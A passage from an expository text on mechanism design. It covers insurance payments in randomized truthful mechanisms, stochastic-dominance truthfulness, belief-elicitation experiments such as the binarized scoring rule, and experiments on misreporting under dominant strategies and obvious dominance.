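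The designer in effect sells each agent insurance, which requires paying people who lose. In the earlier auction of overlapping pairs of items, one bidder valued their pair at 10, won it a third of the time and paid 1 when they won. To insure this bidder, the seller would have to charge 7 for the pair and pay the bidder 3 for losing. Someone who wanted none of the items could then enter, report 10 and collect 3 two times out of three. They would lose money on average only if the seller could make them pay the 7 when they won.

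The method also assumes that an agent's utility depends only on value minus payment, so that 0.32 in cash fully makes up for losing the item. The designer must be able to bear the risk and calculate each agent's average gain, and that calculation can be difficult. For example, Dughmi, Roughgarden and Yan's mechanism for combinatorial auctions can draw from its lottery without calculating the exact probabilities, so it can't calculate exact insurance payments. Dughmi and Peres find that an approximately truthful version of that mechanism allows approximate insurance.

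Their main criticism of their own result is that a mechanism that maximises the sum of agents' values already treats the agents as risk neutral. If the agents are risk averse, the designer should care about their utilities instead, and a different allocation may then be better.

### Insurance when the risk comes from other agents

Dughmi and Peres extend the method to Bayesian mechanisms, in which an agent's payoff also depends on the other agents' types. In the example of two farmers with values of 2 or −1, an honest farmer who wants the project gets 2 under the balanced payments if the other farmer wants it too, and 1.5 otherwise. With insurance, this farmer would get 1.75 in both cases, and a farmer with a value of −1 would lose 0.25 in both cases.

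However, an outsider would have to collect 0.5 from the farmers when their values match and pay them 0.5 when the values differ. No other insurance payments would balance the budget either. With a balanced budget, the two farmers' payoffs must add up to the total value of the decision. They can't always do so if each payoff depends only on that farmer's own value, for the same reason that Groves payments can't balance. A group without an outside insurer therefore can't both balance its budget and remove all the risk.

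Insurance also fails when agents' beliefs about one another depend on their types, as in Crémer and McLean's auctions. Each bidder's average gain in these auctions is zero, so an insured winner would pay exactly what they reported. A bidder with a value of 25 could then report 10 and sometimes win at a price of 10, a lie that the side bets prevent only because they are risky.

### Honesty for gamblers too

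Insured agents may still lie if they enjoy risk. The agent with a value of 0.8 never gains more than 0.32 by being honest, but could gain 0.425 half the time by reporting 0.5. In *Truthfulness and Stochastic Dominance with Monetary Transfers*, Hoefer, Kesselheim and Vöcking look for payments that make honesty optimal for these agents too. They call a mechanism truthful in first-order stochastic dominance if, for every amount x, honesty gives the agent at least as high a chance of gaining x or more as any lie does. Honesty is then optimal for anyone who prefers more money to less. Gibbard's condition for voting rules is similar, but uses a voter's ranking of the options instead of amounts of money.

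Hoefer and colleagues show that such payments exist for every truthful-in-expectation mechanism in which agents simply win or lose and each has a single private value. Losers pay nothing. For a winner, the mechanism draws a random number between 0 and the winner's chance of winning, then charges the lowest report that would have given them a chance of winning at least as high as that number. In the example, the chance of winning equals the report, so a winner who reported 0.8 pays a random price between 0 and 0.8.

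If the agent reports r, their chance of gaining at least x, for any x above 0, is the smaller of r and 0.8 − x. Compared with the honest report of 0.8, a lower report can reduce this chance, and a higher one can't increase it. For example, an agent who reports 1 has the same 50 percent chance of gaining at least 0.3 as an honest agent, but also a 20 percent chance of paying more than the item is worth to them.

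| Payments | Result of honesty at a value of 0.8 | Honesty is optimal for |
|---|---|---|
| r²/2, win or lose | gain 0.48 (80%) or lose 0.32 (20%) | risk-neutral agents |
| Insurance | gain 0.32 for certain | risk-neutral and risk-averse agents |
| Random price for winners | gain between 0 and 0.8 (80%) or nothing (20%) | anyone who prefers more money |

With one agent, this is equivalent to selling the item at a random price. With several bidders, the mechanism picks the winner first and then draws the price, so it doesn't need random prices that guarantee at most one winner. It can therefore use some allocation lotteries that no universally truthful mechanism can reproduce.

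This approach is less general than insurance. In an example from Hoefer and colleagues, a single bidder can receive part of an item. A bidder who values the whole item at 0.5 or less gets a tenth of it free. A bidder with a higher value gets the whole item or nothing on a coin toss and pays 0.2 on average. A bidder with a value of 0.7 therefore gains 0.15 on average by being honest, but can get a certain 0.07 by reporting a value of 0.5 or less. If the seller never pays the bidder, an honest bidder gains nothing at least half the time, so a sufficiently risk-averse one will lie. Insurance removes this incentive by charging this bidder 0.55 if they win the toss and paying them 0.15 if they lose.

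Lavi and Swamy's lotteries can fail in the same way, so Hoefer and colleagues design a replacement. Bidders take turns choosing a bundle, and the price of each item rises when a bidder claims it. The mechanism oversells the items, then delivers each chosen bundle with a fixed probability at the quoted price. Lying could only get a bidder a less attractive bundle with the same probability. The replacement's welfare guarantee is weaker by a factor that grows with the logarithms of the numbers of bidders and items.

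### Rewards other than money

Average scores can be a poor guide to incentives when people care about something else. Students who grade one another's work, for example, may care about the letter grade they receive for their grading, not the exact score behind it. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies mechanisms that score people by comparing their reports with someone else's, because nobody can check the reports directly. The goal is for honesty to give a person the highest chance of reaching any given score, provided that the other person is honest. Honesty is then optimal for everyone who prefers higher scores, though this still depends on what they believe about the other person.

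A simple way to make honesty the best choice regardless of risk attitude is to convert the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. If honesty earns 6 points out of 10 on average and lying earns 5, an honest person wins 60 percent of the time and a liar 50 percent. Everyone who wants the prize prefers the higher chance.

But with a lottery, a careful person may win nothing while a careless one wins the prize. Zhang and colleagues measure this problem by how quickly the average reward rises with effort, relative to the reward's standard deviation. They reduce it by dividing the tasks into groups, holding a separate lottery for each group and averaging the results. For questions with two possible answers, they find it works better to fix how many times each answer may count and randomly flip any excess. People then gain nothing by giving the more common answer too often.

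All these methods assume people understand the probabilities. In *Constrained preference elicitation*, Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2021) describe a mechanism that asks an agent for their least favourite of three prizes and gives them one of the other two at random. Suppose the agent values a book at 1, a pen at 0.1 and a mug at 0. Naming the mug is worth 0.55 on average, and naming the pen is worth 0.5. But if the agent thinks naming the pen would give them a 60 percent chance of the book, they will falsely name the pen. Asking people to choose their favourite from each of several menus, then carrying out one of those choices at random, avoids this problem because honesty is optimal whatever they believe the probabilities are.

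### An experiment on reporting probabilities

Experimenters often measure people's beliefs with a similar prize lottery, the binarized scoring rule. A participant reports a probability q that an event will happen. They win the prize with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if it happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't. Reporting their true belief gives them the highest overall chance of winning, so their attitude to risk shouldn't matter.

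In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested this rule on students in Pittsburgh, with about 60 in each version of the experiment. In each of ten rounds, a computer chose a red or a blue urn. It told participants the probability that it would choose red, and their first task was to report this number back. If the true probability was 80 percent, an honest report had an 84 percent chance of winning the $8 prize, compared with 83 percent for a report of 70 percent and 75 percent for a report of 50 percent.

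All participants read that accurate reports would give them the best chance of winning. The versions differed in what else they learned about the payments.

| Additional information | False reports | False reports when the true probability wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| A short description of the rule | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| The exact chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
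| The exact chances and a calculator for combining them | 32.5% | 39.8% |

Showing participants the incentives therefore made them less honest. In another version, participants saw their chances of winning only after each round. The share of false reports rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.2 percent in the last two.

Participants who saw the exact chances tended to shift their reports towards 50 percent. Reporting 70 percent instead of 80 percent lowers the chance of winning from 96 to 91 percent if the urn is red, but raises it from 36 to 51 percent if it is blue. This trade looks attractive to someone who forgets that red is four times as likely, or who wants a reasonable chance of winning in both cases. The calculator removed the bias towards the middle but not all the extra false reports.

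Ordinary risk aversion doesn't explain the results. The rule should work for any attitude to risk, and participants' choices between gambles and certain payments didn't predict who would misreport. Danz and colleagues also tested the quadratic scoring rule from Conitzer's example, which makes honesty optimal only for risk-neutral people. Showing participants the incentives raised false reports under that rule from 25.6 to 39.2 percent, and risk attitudes didn't predict those either.

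Another 162 people chose between pairs of lottery tickets with the same chances of winning as before, but with no mention of beliefs or honesty. Most did not choose the pair with the best overall chance of winning.

Danz and colleagues propose these two comparisons as minimum tests of whether a rule is incentive compatible in practice, which they call behavioural incentive compatibility. To pass, learning about the incentives should make people more honest, and most people should choose the supposedly best option when they see only the incentives. The binarized scoring rule fails both tests. Rees-Jones (2024) instead uses the term for the assumption that people follow their incentives apart from mistakes the researcher has modelled.

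The errors can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated an experiment in which people estimated how well they had done in a competition. Without the exact incentives, men put their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. With them, the difference was 4 points and not statistically significant.

In their review *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) conclude that the most popular methods of eliciting beliefs discourage truthful reports. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared such methods with unpaid questions online. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of their study, the methods' theoretical advantages don't always produce better data.

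One weakness of these rules is that small lies cost very little. Reporting 70 percent instead of 80 percent reduces a participant's average winnings by 8 cents. Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less precise information, such as which event is more likely, and paying participants only if they are right, which usually makes a wrong answer cost more.

### Bidding too much

Common-value auctions require harder reasoning because bidders must allow for the winner's curse. In experiments that John Kagel and Dan Levin published in 1986, each bidder received a private estimate within a fixed distance of the item's true value, and the highest bidder won and paid their own bid. Experienced bidders in groups of three or four usually made a profit, though less than in equilibrium. In groups of six or seven, they bid more aggressively and lost money on average.

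Bidders need to be more cautious in larger groups. If their estimates are uniformly distributed up to 10 above or below the true value, the highest of four is 6 too high on average, and the highest of seven is 7.5 too high. A direct mechanism could correct for this on the bidders' behalf, but they would then have to trust that reporting their estimates honestly was in their interest.

### Mistakes when honesty is a dominant strategy

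People also misreport when honesty is a dominant strategy and they don't have to predict what anyone else will do. Shengwu Li tested this with 144 students at Ohio State University, who bid for money prizes in groups of four. Half the groups used sealed bids in a second-price auction, where bidders do best by bidding their true value. The other half used an ascending auction, in which the price rises until only one bidder is left, and bidders do best by dropping out when the price reaches their true value.

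The students later played a game that gave out prizes by random priority. In one version they ranked the prizes in advance, and in the other they took turns choosing from the prizes that were left. Honesty is a dominant strategy in both versions.

| Measure | Sealed bids or rankings | Ascending auction or choosing in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the auction price, rounds 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
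| Average error in the auction price, rounds 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Prize games with a different result from honest play | 36% | 7% |

The price errors are large compared with the winner's profit, which would have averaged only about $4 per auction if everyone had been honest. Higher stakes didn't eliminate mistakes. When 404 other students played the prize game once for twelve times as much money, 40 percent of the games in which players ranked the prizes had the wrong result, compared with 8 percent of those in which players chose in turn.

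Li explains the difference with a stricter requirement called obvious dominance. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at every point where an agent might depart from it, the worst possible result of following it is at least as good as the best possible result of departing. Suppose a bidder values an item at 10 and the price in an ascending auction has reached 7. A bidder who drops out gets nothing, and one who stays in until the price reaches 10 can't lose money. With sealed bids, an honest bidder might gain nothing, while one who bids 12 might win at a very low price. To see that the higher bid never helps, the bidder has to consider each possible rival bid separately.

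In a later experiment in Berlin, with 66 to 72 participants in each of five auction formats, presentation mattered more than obvious dominance. Some participants submitted sealed bids and then watched a price clock rise until it reached their bids. After the first few rounds, this display alone produced about half of the improvement Li had found with an ascending auction. Seeing other bidders drop out produced almost 40 percent. Being able to bid live, which is what makes honesty obviously dominant, added only 12 percent, which was not statistically significant.

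Researchers have also found mistakes outside the laboratory. In the US system that matches medical graduates with hospitals, some applicants misreport their preferences even though honesty is a dominant strategy for them. Making honesty a dominant strategy, rather than only the best choice on average, therefore doesn't guarantee honest reports.

### What laboratory experiments can measure

Experimenters can identify false reports because they assign participants their values or tell them the true probabilities. In a real auction, the designer usually sees only the bids. Experimenters can also change one feature at a time, which helps separate possible causes. Of the false reports made when the true probability wasn't 50 percent, Danz and colleagues attribute about 38 percent to the reporting task itself, 25 percent to trouble combining the chances of winning, and 37 percent to other features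 of the incentives.

Rates of misreporting may differ outside these experiments, because most participants were students who had just learned the rules and were playing for small sums. A company in a high-value auction, for example, can hire advisers and practise beforehand. In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Tell Us About the Real World?*, Levitt and List (2006) argue that behaviour also depends on how closely people are watched, the context of the decision and how the participants were selected.

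These experiments also don't show whether people are more honest when honesty is a dominant strategy than when it is optimal only on average. In the urn experiment 41.5 percent of reports were false, and in the prize game 36 percent of results were wrong. These rates can't be compared directly, because the tasks differ and one false ranking can change the result for a whole group of four. A fair comparison would use both kinds of mechanism for the same decision, with similar participants, stakes and explanations of the rules.
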